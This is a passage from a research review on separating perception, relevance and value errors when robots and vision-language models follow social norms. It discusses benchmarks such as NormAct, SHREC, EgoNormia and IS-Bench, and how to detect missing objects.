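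The experiment also does not separate perception from values. Unlike "person 3 is in the way," which describes the scene, "the robot should yield to person 3" is advice about what to do. A model that had seen person 3 but given them too little weight could improve just as much by following that advice.

In the third row of the table, all three models did slightly better after receiving their own answers, although these contained nothing that the models had not already worked out from the same images. The differences are only about 3 or 4 percentage points, and for each model they could easily be due to chance. If the differences are real, they illustrate a more general weakness of question tests, since the models could report facts that they did not fully use when simply picking a waypoint.

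A question helps a model considerably by directing it to what matters. Asking whether person 3 is in the robot's way already identifies person 3 and implies that their position is important. A robot carrying a glass across a living room gets no such prompt. It might correctly answer that two people are talking, then plan a route between them five minutes later because no question directed it to consider their conversation. Models in *SafetyALFRED* showed a similar gap between answering questions about household hazards and acting on them.

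A correct answer is therefore evidence that a model can detect a feature, but not that it would use that feature unprompted. Cai and colleagues similarly point out that most datasets in this field test whether a model can perceive and interpret a scene, while a robot also has to turn that understanding into movement. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model that cannot choose between "ahead" and "to the left" might still steer safely around the person.

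### Danger levels in images from a robot's camera

Small models have trouble judging even distance, which is simpler than social relevance. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) sorted 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera into four levels of danger, loosely based on Hall's zones. "High" meant that someone was so close that a collision or discomfort was unavoidable unless the robot acted at once. "Moderate" meant that the robot should adjust its path, "low" that it should monitor a person at a safe distance, and "minimum" that there was no risk.

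They then asked three VLMs to choose a level for each image, using a short prompt, a more detailed one and one that led the model through step-by-step reasoning. They also trained the models further on 200 labelled images. Averaged over the prompts, accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after this training. Random guessing would give 25%, and choosing "moderate" for every image would give 33%.

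Detection of high danger was more uneven. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 40% of the high-danger images, InternVL3.5 3% and SmolVLM2 2%. With the reasoning prompt and one round of training, Qwen recognised 79%, but it also raised many false alarms and did badly on the other levels. A program that labelled every image highly dangerous would find 100% of the high-danger images, but a robot relying on it could never go near a person.

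(The paper's scores do not entirely agree with one another. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, its average for the short prompt is 0.303, while the configuration it describes as best overall scores 0.290. Small differences between the scores therefore deserve little weight.)

Each model also had to draw a box around the person responsible for the danger. Rudas and Kuzmenko scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The average score was 0.204 when the model judged the danger level correctly and 0.215 when it did not. Qwen located people much better than the other two models, but its boxes were only slightly better for the dangerous images it recognised (0.488) than for those it missed (0.464).

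Rudas and Kuzmenko conclude that a correct danger label does not show that the model has identified the person who poses the risk. This is a sensible warning for anyone planning to use such labels as a safety check, but the comparison is weak evidence that the models judged danger without regard to where people were. Accuracy was so close to chance that many of the correct labels must have been lucky guesses, and a lucky guess should come with a box no better or worse than usual. The comparison would be much more informative with a model that was right 90% of the time.

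These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They are small enough to be practical to run on a robot's own computer, but they are much smaller than the leading models, and the study does not show how those would perform. Rudas and Kuzmenko recommend testing larger models to find out whether size is what limits performance.

The danger labels combine a judgement of how close the person is with a judgement of how much that matters. A model could correctly estimate a distance of half a metre and still call the danger "low". The researchers assigned the labels by eye, without measured distances, so they may have misjudged some distances too. The models also had to state a distance zone and an estimate in metres, but the researchers scored only the danger level and the box. Scoring the distances against measured ones would have shown whether the models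 misjudged how far away people were or how dangerous that distance was.

### Social errors by a tabletop robot

Norms also apply to what a robot says and when. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 403 videos of people talking to Jibo, a small tabletop robot that can turn its head and body but has no arms and cannot move around. The videos come from three earlier studies in which Jibo acted as a storytelling companion or a wellness coach in student rooms and private homes.

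Three trained students marked moments when Jibo behaved well or made a social error, gave reasons, and suggested what it should have done instead. In one recording, Jibo asks whether the user is ready, and the user leaves the room. Jibo then says "Let's get on with the face recognition" to nobody. The annotator suggested that Jibo should have waited for the user to return.

The students made more than 10,000 annotations. Lee and colleagues built eight tasks from the roughly 8,000 the students agreed on, and tested 18 models on samples of them. They also had human annotators do the same tasks with the same instructions.

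| Task | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a moment as good behaviour, error or neither | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Decide whether a moment contains an error | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Choose what the user did just before | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Choose how the robot responded | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Choose the reason for an error | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Choose what the robot should have done | 0.48 | 0.54 |

(The other two tasks concern which social skills are involved, such as judging engagement or taking turns.) In the first row's task, half of the examples were errors, so a program that always answered "error" would have been right 50% of the time, which is higher than any model's score and not far below the human score.

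Poor perception does not explain all of this. In another recording, a user tells a long, personal story and Jibo only thanks them for sharing. The annotators counted this as an error because Jibo should have repeated something specific to show that it had listened. A model with the transcript has every word of the exchange, so if it calls Jibo's reply good behaviour, it is probably applying a more lenient norm than the annotators.

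The effect of adding examples supports this explanation. When Lee and colleagues included a few solved examples in GPT-4o's prompt, its score for choosing the reason for an error rose from 0.39 to 0.55, and its score for choosing a better action rose from 0.39 to 0.48. The examples added no information about the scene being judged, but the researchers think that seeing them made the annotators' standards clearer to the model. However, GPT-4o's score for deciding whether there was an error fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

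The students based 77% of their annotations on what was said, so SHREC mostly tests understanding of conversation. The main exception was engagement, where visual cues contributed to 60% of judgements. A model given only a transcript cannot see the user leave the room, although the user's silence might be a clue.

In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Weiner and Korpan tested Google's robot-planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, on two of the tasks. With the transcript alone, the model correctly classified 29.6% of moments as good behaviour, error or neither. Adding one still image raised this to 31.1%. In naming a relevant social skill, its score fell from 38.2% to 34.2% when the image was added.

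GPT-4o-mini, a much older general model, had scored 26% and 41% on the same tasks using transcripts. The comparison is loose because Weiner and Korpan used only the storytelling recordings, whereas Lee and colleagues drew half of their examples for the first task from the wellness studies. It also does not show whether training for robotics helps or harms social judgement, since the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

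A single still image is a weak test of vision here because it can show an empty chair but not whether the user left a second ago or a minute ago. Weiner and Korpan tried full video on only five recordings. The model changed its label for one recording when they added a still image, and for two others when they used video instead. Five recordings are too few to tell whether these changes were improvements.

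Weiner and Korpan also noticed that both models tended to label moments as good behaviour, including many that the annotators had left unmarked. The models may have applied different standards from the annotators, or they may have failed to see what happened. One could distinguish these explanations by asking a model first whether the user is still in the room and then whether Jibo should carry on, but most of SHREC's tasks include only the second kind of question.

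### Learning about errors from people's reactions

A robot that has missed something may still find out from the people around it, who tend to frown, laugh or step back when a robot does something wrong. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. The researchers had secretly arranged for the arm to drop one. A program that tracked 17 facial movements detected the drop about three seconds later. With five new people and different tasks, it missed about a quarter of the errors and took about six seconds to detect the others.

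All the program's false alarms occurred when people reacted to something else the robot did, such as putting an object in the right place. A smile of relief and a smile of embarrassment may involve much the same muscles. The program also missed the error with two people who showed no visible reaction to the drop, although both said afterwards that they had noticed it. Three seconds is also a long time for some norms. A robot moving at one metre per second would have passed between the two people in the living room before it detected their annoyance.

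Newer systems work much better when they have been trained on data from the same person. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed people from below with a camera worn round the neck while they watched videos of people and robots making mistakes. Their program distinguished reactions to errors from neutral expressions 66% of the time for new people, and 85% of the time after training on 5% of the same person's data. The researchers picked that 5% at random, so it may include moments from the clips used for testing, which would make the task easier. A program that used ordinary video frames was right 52% of the time. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success in detecting repeated errors from the reactions of people whose data was used in training, but does not test the method on new people.

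An open competition shows how hard it is for programs to read strangers' reactions. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) supplied webcam recordings of people at home watching failures and ordinary events, with varied lighting and camera angles. The organisers' own program scored 0.502 at telling the two apart, on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5. A second program used about two seconds of someone's face to judge whether they expected an action to end badly, and scored 0.564 where guessing gives 0.5. Three teams beat the organisers' program in at least one part of the competition.

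In public places, people also laugh or show surprise for other reasons. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot sometimes forgot the cup or the coffee capsule, partly by design. People laughed during 35% of its errors, but they also laughed at other times in 33% of all visits. They reacted to friends, phones and passers-by as well as to the robot, and groups produced the most reactions of both kinds.

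Even when a robot reads someone's facial expression correctly, it learns only that something may be wrong. The same frown could follow a perception error, a value error or a slipping wheel. The coffee robot's users sometimes also talked about what had gone wrong. A robot that could understand such remarks might learn which fact it had missed, such as that there was no cup under the machine.

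## Experiments that supply the missing information

The coffee robot gets a remark such as "there's no cup" only after it has made its mistake. Researchers can instead state the missing fact beforehand, just as someone could tell John about the woman on the subway, and keep the scene, task and available actions the same.

The text these experiments add is called a *cue*. It may state a fact about the scene ("two people are talking"), a category of norm ("be polite") or a specific rule ("don't walk between people who are talking"). If the fact alone changes the agent's route, the agent already had a norm it could apply. If only the rule changes it, the agent probably lacked the norm or hadn't connected it with the scene. If neither does, the agent may be giving the norm too little weight or failing to carry out its plan.

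### Six cues for the same scenes

NormAct, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses this method in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the agent can reach its goal by either following or breaking a norm that its instructions do not mention. One goal is to go to a rubbish bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view. The planner receives a picture from the agent's viewpoint, a copy in which every object has a number, and a list of the visible objects. It then chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as speaking to someone, picking something up or waiting. (The numbers and the list do some of the work of perception, so a robot with only a camera would have a harder task.)

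One evaluator checks whether the planner's actions reached the goal, and another checks whether they followed the norm. Saying that it ought to be polite doesn't count towards a planner's score. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of 1,650 trials per cue. Without a cue, the planners met the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. A reminder of the norm's category, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised norm compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%.

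The researchers tried three more cues with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Cue | Goal met | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Text from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

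The description of relevant facts worked almost as well as the rule. In the road task, the description mentions a marked crossing between the agent and its destination but does not tell the agent to use it. Gemini evidently had many of these norms already and could act on them once it received the relevant facts in words.

The retrieved norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 statements about what people expect in particular settings. A search program picked the five that best matched each task and scene, but these hardly changed Gemini's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant evidence in a scene is harder than getting access to norms.

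The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that good selection made a much larger difference than whether the text contained facts or norms. A person chose the facts, but a program chose the norms, and nobody checked whether its choices were relevant. When a person chose the norm as well, compliance was 70.4%.

Some of the descriptions also contain hints. In the task with a ball in someone else's bedroom, the description includes the sentence "You need to consider whether you should enter". That task is one eleventh of the benchmark, so this hint can explain at most 9 of the 45.5 percentage points that the descriptions added to compliance. Milder hints elsewhere, such as a warning that the agent's movement may interfere with someone, could explain some more.

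An agent can also comply with a norm by doing very little. In one task, the agent is thirsty in a friend's house, and any plan that never picks anything up counts as respecting the friend's belongings. In another, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions when some people nearby are talking to each other and someone else is free. Across the three planners, stating the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that met both the norm and the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of all trials with the rule, the planner neither interrupted anyone nor asked anyone for directions.

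### Taps, dishes and mops

Three of the tasks concern looking after shared resources. The agent has to wash its hands where a tap is running, eat bread from a bowl, or clean the floor with a mop. The norms are to turn off the tap, wash the bowl and put the mop back.

| Norm followed, all three planners | No cue | Category | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
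| Wash the used bowl | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Return the mop | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |

Each percentage is based on 150 trials, so the slight fall for the tap between the second and third columns could easily be due to chance, but the zeros could not. Without a cue, the planners ate the bread in 64.7% of trials and mopped the floor in 62.7%, and never cleaned up afterwards.

The failures with the bowl and the mop look like errors of relevance or value, and better vision would not have helped much with them. At the start, the mop is where it belongs and nobody has eaten from the bowl, so the planner has to anticipate a mess that it will make. An episode also ends when the planner judges the task complete, so a planner that treats "eat the bread" as the whole task will stop once the bread is eaten.

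In the road-crossing task, by contrast, explicitly instructing the planners to use the crosswalk barely changed compliance, which was 37.3% without a cue and 38.7% with the instruction. In the queueing task, the instruction not to cut in line raised compliance only to 32.0%. Planners that broke a rule they had been given may have failed to find the crosswalk or the end of the queue, or may have been unable to direct the agent there, since their actions name a destination object and the simulator chooses the route.

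### A model that writes the cue

A robot in someone's home won't have a researcher to describe each scene, so Zhao and colleagues trained NormPredictor, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, to write a cue from the picture and the goal. They trained it on 1,100 artificial images, 100 for each task, with two-sentence descriptions of the evidence and the norm. NormPredictor identified the right norm for 67.3% of the test scenes, and its cues raised Gemini's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%.

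When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor, compliance was still 36.7%. Part of the improvement therefore came from norms that it could predict from the goal alone, which is easier with only eleven tasks, all of them in its training data. But only 15.8% of the trials without the picture met both the norm and the goal, a smaller share than with no cue at all. The picture seems to have helped NormPredictor write cues that the planner could follow while still achieving the goal.

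Even a correct cue did not ensure good behaviour. In the scenes with the ball in the bedroom, 94% of NormPredictor's cues were right, but Gemini met both the norm and the goal in only 16% of the scenes.

### What an error label records

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini assign a cause to every trial that missed the goal, the norm or both. "Norm inference" means that the planner did not identify the norm. "Cue-to-action" means that it had the necessary information but did not turn it into the right action. "Perception-grounding" means that it misidentified a person, object, state or path. "Goal–norm trade-off" means that it pursued either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other.

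| Share of all trials | No cue | Category | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm inference | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Goal–norm trade-off | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| The other two labels together | 25.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |

By this count, perception explains at most a third of the failures without a cue. But GPT-4o-mini was instructed to choose "norm inference" when a planner showed little or no sign of having inferred the norm. A planner that overlooked a queue would also show no sign of having inferred the norm, so the label can include perception errors that cannot be identified from the planner's output.

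One of the researchers agreed with 97 of 120 labels from GPT-4o-mini, or 81%, but could see each label while deciding, which probably raised the agreement. Failures to identify the norm became much rarer as the cues became more explicit, and the labels are better evidence of that trend than of the exact share of any one cause.

### EgoNormia's opposite answer

In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict NormAct's. They wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday activities. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming could help at once, keep away, or get to dry ground first. The model has to pick the most appropriate action and the best justification for it.

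Some models received only the question, some also received a text description of the scene, and others received frames from the video. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a VLM, wrote the descriptions. The table gives the share of questions for which a model chose both the right action and the right justification.

| Model | Question only | Text description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
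| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |

People scored 92.4%. The first column is low partly by design, because the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing anything.

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the tasks. They attributed under 25% of errors to perception and over 70% to normative reasoning, meaning the model misjudged which actions were sensible or which norm should take priority.

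The other results fit that division less neatly, because better input and better reasoning each made a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost three times as well with the video as with its own description of it, so the description must have left out much that the model could use. But o3-mini, which is better at reasoning, scored 41.5% with the same descriptions.

### Perception, relevance and the person who writes the description

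In NormAct, adding the relevant facts removed a net 58% of Gemini's norm violations. Such a large improvement may seem odd, because EgoNormia's labels suggest that perception causes under a quarter of errors.

The most likely explanation is that a description written by a person both supplies facts and selects the ones that matter. A picture of the lost traveller's surroundings also contains objects that have no bearing on whom to ask, while the cue mentions only the people who are talking and the one who is free. A planner that had already detected all of these people would still benefit from the cue, because the selection corrects a relevance error. EgoNormia's annotators would not have counted that as a perception error, since the model's reasoning could describe the people correctly.

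If EgoNormia's limit of 25% for perception also held in NormAct, at least a third of Gemini's violations would be relevance errors (58 − 25 = 33). This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks used different models, scenes and tasks. EgoNormia also gives the model five possible answers per question, which direct it to what matters, so relevance errors should be less common there. The same ambiguity affects the earlier SocialNav-SUB experiment, in which popular human answers improved a model's answers to social questions.

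There is also reason to doubt the 25%. Rezaei and colleagues classify "situational misinterpretation" as a normative failure, separate from incorrect perception. In one of their examples, a model mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. Under the terms used here, that is a perception error, because the model misidentified what people were doing.

The researchers made the wrong answers by having a language model change the context, for instance by altering someone's role or intention, and then write an action that would be right in the new context. A model that misreads the video may therefore find a wrong answer that fits its misreading, even if its later reasoning is sound. Its written reasoning may also omit whatever determined the answer.

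Retrieval also gave different results in the two studies. In EgoNormia it raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while in NormAct it raised Gemini's compliance by only 3 percentage points. EgoNormia retrieved examples from its own benchmark, which share its format and annotators' standards, while NormAct retrieved general statements from elsewhere. When only the choice of action was scored, GPT-4o rose from 44.9% to 51.0% with randomly chosen examples and to 54.5% with well-matched ones. Most of that improvement apparently came from including any examples at all.

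### Tests in which the facts are already in the input

If a model is given the relevant facts in words and still acts badly, a faulty camera cannot plausibly explain the failure. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) comes close to testing this with 8,707 artificial household images, each paired with a text that states the robot's task, what is visible and any background the picture cannot show. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area while a woman has stopped to look through a box of mementos. Each possible next action favours a different value, such as efficiency, privacy or emotional support.

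Han and colleagues first asked ten VLMs to choose the action they considered most appropriate. The models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told them to prioritise a particular value. When that value differed from the one behind a model's original choice, the models chose a suitable action only about 20% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 13% to 25%.

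Random guessing would have done about as well, with about 20% correct. But when the requested value matched the models' original choice, they were right 65% to 80% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. They seem to have mostly kept to their preferred action whatever the instruction.

To check whether the models understood which action served which value, the researchers asked them. Even when a model matched the action to its value correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. The facts were in the input, the priority was stated, and the model recognised the connection between them, so this is about as clear a case of a value error as these experiments offer.

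This finding may not apply to better planners, since most of the ten models have only 2 to 8 billion parameters. Language models also wrote the scenes and assigned the values. Further training raised one model's accuracy on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%, although the model may have learned how the dataset's actions were labelled as well as how to follow the instruction. The instructions were more abstract than NormAct's rules. A model told to "prioritise privacy" has to work out what privacy requires, whereas a rule against entering someone's bedroom without permission names the forbidden action.

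*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) uses text instead of images. Its benchmark, EAPrivacy, presents scenes in a formal planning language that lists objects and their locations, with written cues such as "Visual: 5 people at table". In the benchmark's third part, a model learns that someone has hidden a gift and is then instructed to move everything from that place, without being told to leave the gift alone.

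The 16 models disturbed or revealed the private item in 71% to 98% of the plans they wrote. Most did much better when choosing among three ready-made actions, one of which violated privacy. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort chose correctly every time but violated privacy in 78% of its plans. Guessing would probably have scored about 67%, since two of the three actions were harmless, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-5's perfect score.

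GPT-5 therefore had both the norm and a description of the gift. Unlike the instruction to move everything, the ready-made actions drew attention to the gift as something that might need different treatment. This fits a relevance error well, although a model might also have recognised the wish for secrecy and given the explicit instruction more weight. Poor planning may have contributed too, since GPT-5 completed almost none of the task without violating privacy, and several other models tried to pick up objects that were underneath something else.

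Text does not rule out every misunderstanding of the scene, either. In an easier part of EAPrivacy, models had to list the sensitive objects on a piece of furniture. Fourteen of the 16 models tended to interpret "sensitive" as dangerous or fragile, so they listed knives and glass cups but overlooked private documents. None of the four kinds of error describes this misunderstanding of a word very well.

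### Hints, captions and damaged images

Safety experiments can vary the amount of help in a similar way. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *IS-Bench*, gave 16 VLMs household tasks in 161 simulated scenes with 388 hazards, such as a power strip beside a mug into which the agent has to pour tea. The weakest hint was a general reminder to consider hazards. A stronger one told the model to list the risks before planning, and the strongest stated the safety conditions it had to meet. These are the results for GPT-4o:

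| Hint | Task completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
| List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| Safety conditions stated | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |

(The last column gives the share of necessary safety steps that the agent took before a risky action.)

The instruction to list risks adds no new fact about the scene or new rule, yet GPT-4o took precautions far more often with it. In many cases, then, it could already have noticed the hazard but didn't look for it. It also finished far fewer tasks, so the share it completed safely did not change. The strongest hint worked best, but a condition such as "no electrical appliances nearby when pouring water" both draws attention to the power strip and states the norm, so its success does not show whether the model had lacked the attention or the norm.

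Lu and colleagues also changed the visual information while keeping the weakest hint. When they drew boxes around the objects that the agent could handle, the share of hazards that models identified before planning rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and by 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The boxes do not show which objects are dangerous, so the improvement is fairly good evidence of perception errors. The models' own captions did not help and sometimes did harm. Accurate descriptions of the initial layout led to much safer behaviour, but the researchers suspect that these descriptions revealed some of the hazards.

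Like NormAct's retrieved norms, the captions were selected by a program, and neither helped much. Facts and norms have mostly been useful when a person chose them with the task in mind, or when a model such as NormPredictor chose them after learning from examples of good choices.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, removing information, in *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*. They damaged 1,230 pictures of robot tasks in 30 ways, including blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness, to make 36,900 distorted images. They then compared the outputs of 15 VLMs and 15 vision-language-action models on each distorted image with their outputs on the original.

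Lens blur mainly affected the VLMs, while one kind of noise mainly affected the action models. In one example, a VLM picked out the correct banana in both the clean and the damaged picture, but the action model could not locate it and took the wrong one. In 1,500 runs with a real robot arm, the stability of the VLMs' answers had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the arm's performance, compared with 0.67 for the action models. A robot can therefore describe a scene accurately while acting on a poorer reading of the same image.

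These tasks involved picking up, pushing and pouring, but not norms. The scores also measure consistency with the model's own output from the clean image, so a model that makes the same mistake both times gets a perfect score. But the method could extend to norms. If a robot with unchanged instructions interrupted conversations more often as its images became blurrier, the extra interruptions would be due to perception.

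### Robots that ask

A robot can sometimes get a missing fact by asking. KnowNo, a method that Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues introduced in 2023, helps a language-model planner decide when to ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one. The planner writes several possible next steps, and a language model gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

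The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a guarantee. The designers collect N example situations with known correct answers and calculate a score for each:

sᵢ = 1 − p(correct option)

They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, which is q. The robot then keeps every option for which

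p(option) ≥ 1 − q

If new situations are statistically similar to the examples, the options it keeps will include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee holds even for a bad planner, but a robot with a bad planner has to ask many more questions. Suppose ε is 0.1, and in a fifth of the examples the planner overlooks a conversation and gives the polite route a probability below 0.01. Then q is above 0.99, the threshold is below 0.01, and the robot will keep almost every option and ask almost every time. If the examples include no conversations, the robot may instead be confident that the straight route is best, keep only that option and never ask.

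Later methods try to have the robot ask fewer or better questions. Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac proposed introspective planning in 2024. Their planner uses earlier examples to reason about what is ambiguous or unsafe before it scores its options. In *Explore until Confident*, from the same year, Ren and others had a robot find the missing fact itself by looking around a building, and used conformal prediction to decide when it had seen enough to answer a question about the building.

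The wording of a robot's question affects how well we can diagnose its errors. If the robot asks "Are you two talking?" and goes around the pair after hearing yes, it already had the norm. If it asks "Which way should I go?", the person makes the decision for it. KnowNo's questions are of this second kind, so a good outcome does not show whether the robot had lacked a fact, a norm or a sensible priority.

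### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment could separate the errors better by supplying facts and rules both alone and together. Zhao and colleagues have already filled three of the four cells for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Norm followed | No rule | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Relevant facts described | 67.1% | Not tested |

Supplying the facts removed 58% of the violations, and supplying the rule removed 62%. If the two effects were independent, supplying both would leave about 16% of the original violations (0.42 × 0.38), and compliance would be about 88%. If both removed the same violations, compliance would stay near 70%.

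To distinguish perception from relevance, the description should be a complete inventory of the scene. Someone who does not know the task or the norm would list every person and object, with their positions and activities, so that "two people are talking" appears among forty other facts. The errors should then produce these patterns:

| What is wrong | Neither | Inventory | Rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
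| Perception | Breaks norm | Follows | Breaks | Follows |
| Relevance | Breaks | Breaks | Follows | Follows |
| Norm missing | Breaks | Breaks | Follows | Follows |
| Perception, and norm missing | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Follows |
| Norm has too little weight, or poor execution | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

The fourth row shows why both repairs should be tested together: neither has any effect alone, so any division of the blame would depend on which repair came first. Relevance errors and missing norms produce the same pattern, but a short description of only the relevant fact should correct a relevance error and not a missing norm. The agent's written plan would help separate the two causes in the last row, since an agent with poor execution would plan the right route and then fail to take it.

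Results from real agents will be less clear-cut. A rule about conversations may prompt an agent to look for a conversation, which would make a perception error look like a relevance error. An explicit rule may also lead a planner to give a norm more weight. With 550 scenes in each cell, the margin of error on the interaction between the two cues would be about eight percentage points, small enough to tell 88% from 70% but too large to detect small effects.

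The norm should not apply in half of the scenes, such as one where two people stand back to back looking at their phones. Otherwise, if an agent responded to every cue by keeping away from everyone, the cue would seem to have corrected its violations. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with blurred pictures. If blur increased violations when the agent had only the rule, but not when it also had the inventory, the extra violations would be perception errors.

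## Tests of noticing missing items and wasted effort

A robot can measure its distance from a person by detecting the person, but it can't detect a missing fork in the same way, because even a complete list of the objects on a table wouldn't include it. To notice that the fork is missing, the robot has to know what should be on the table, look everywhere the fork might be, and have a detector reliable enough that not finding the fork is evidence that it is missing.

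### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose a robot is looking for the scissors that belong in the living room, and there is a 0.2 probability that they are missing. It has searched 60% of the room, and its detector finds 80% of the items in view. If the scissors are in the room and equally likely to be anywhere, the robot has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of having found them, and a 0.52 chance of having found nothing. If they are missing, it is certain to find nothing (assuming the detector never mistakes another object for scissors). By Bayes' rule,

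P(missing | not found) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52) ≈ 0.32

So an unsuccessful search of more than half the room raises the probability only from 0.20 to 0.32. The same calculation gives these results for other searches:

| Share of room searched | Detector finds | Probability that the scissors are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 100%, twice | 80% | 0.86 |
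| 100% | 100% | 1 |

Finishing the search helps much more here than perfecting the detector. The fourth row assumes the two searches fail independently, which is often false. If the scissors are under a newspaper, an agent that looks a second time from the same place will miss them again.

### Knowing what should be there

Two projects from 2022 gave simulated robots expectations about where things belong. In Housekeep, by Yash Kant and colleagues, an agent must tidy a house without being told which objects are out of place. The researchers asked people where they would expect to find objects from 268 categories in tidy and untidy homes, and judged the agent against their answers. TIDEE, by Gabriel Sarch and colleagues, learns to recognise objects that look out of place, then searches the home for somewhere better to put them.

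A misplaced object is easier to notice than a missing one because it is visible. A robot that detects a shoe on the dining table can look up where shoes go, but it can notice a missing fork only if it expects one to be there. General expectations can also be wrong for a particular home, since a table for four needs only three forks if one of the guests is a baby.

Language models can be bad at finding what is missing from a text, even when they have the complete original to compare it with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. It graded them by F1 score, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, with 95% on sequences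 of numbers, 87% on poems and 31% on proposed changes to software.

Fu and colleagues also tried adding lines instead of removing them. Three models scored about 99% at finding Harry Potter lines inserted into poems, but only 30–74% at finding lines that were missing. The researchers suggest that this is due to attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on other parts of its input, because a gap provides nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", the three models' average scores rose from 36–67% to 52–83%. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the markers also show the number and position of the gaps, which would help any reader.

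Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for household use, since a table is more likely to lack one fork than half its cutlery. But the benchmark contains only text, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier that were given exact copies of both versions. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could do the task perfectly with two exact lists. A robot's designer could use such a program, but the robot would still have to work out what belongs on the table and detect what is there.

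### Parts that models see after someone removes them

A detector can also report things that are not there. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited 118 photographs to remove a part that an object would normally have, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser. They asked ten VLMs whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible 93% to 98% of the time on the original photographs, but correctly reported it as not visible only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones.

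These errors are the reverse of those in the scissors example. Suppose a part has a 0.2 probability of being missing, and the robot uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest score on the edited photographs. At the rates in this test, if the model answered "not visible", the probability that the part is missing would rise to 0.87, but if it answered that the part is visible, the probability would fall only to 0.12. The robot would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would overlook more than half of the missing parts.

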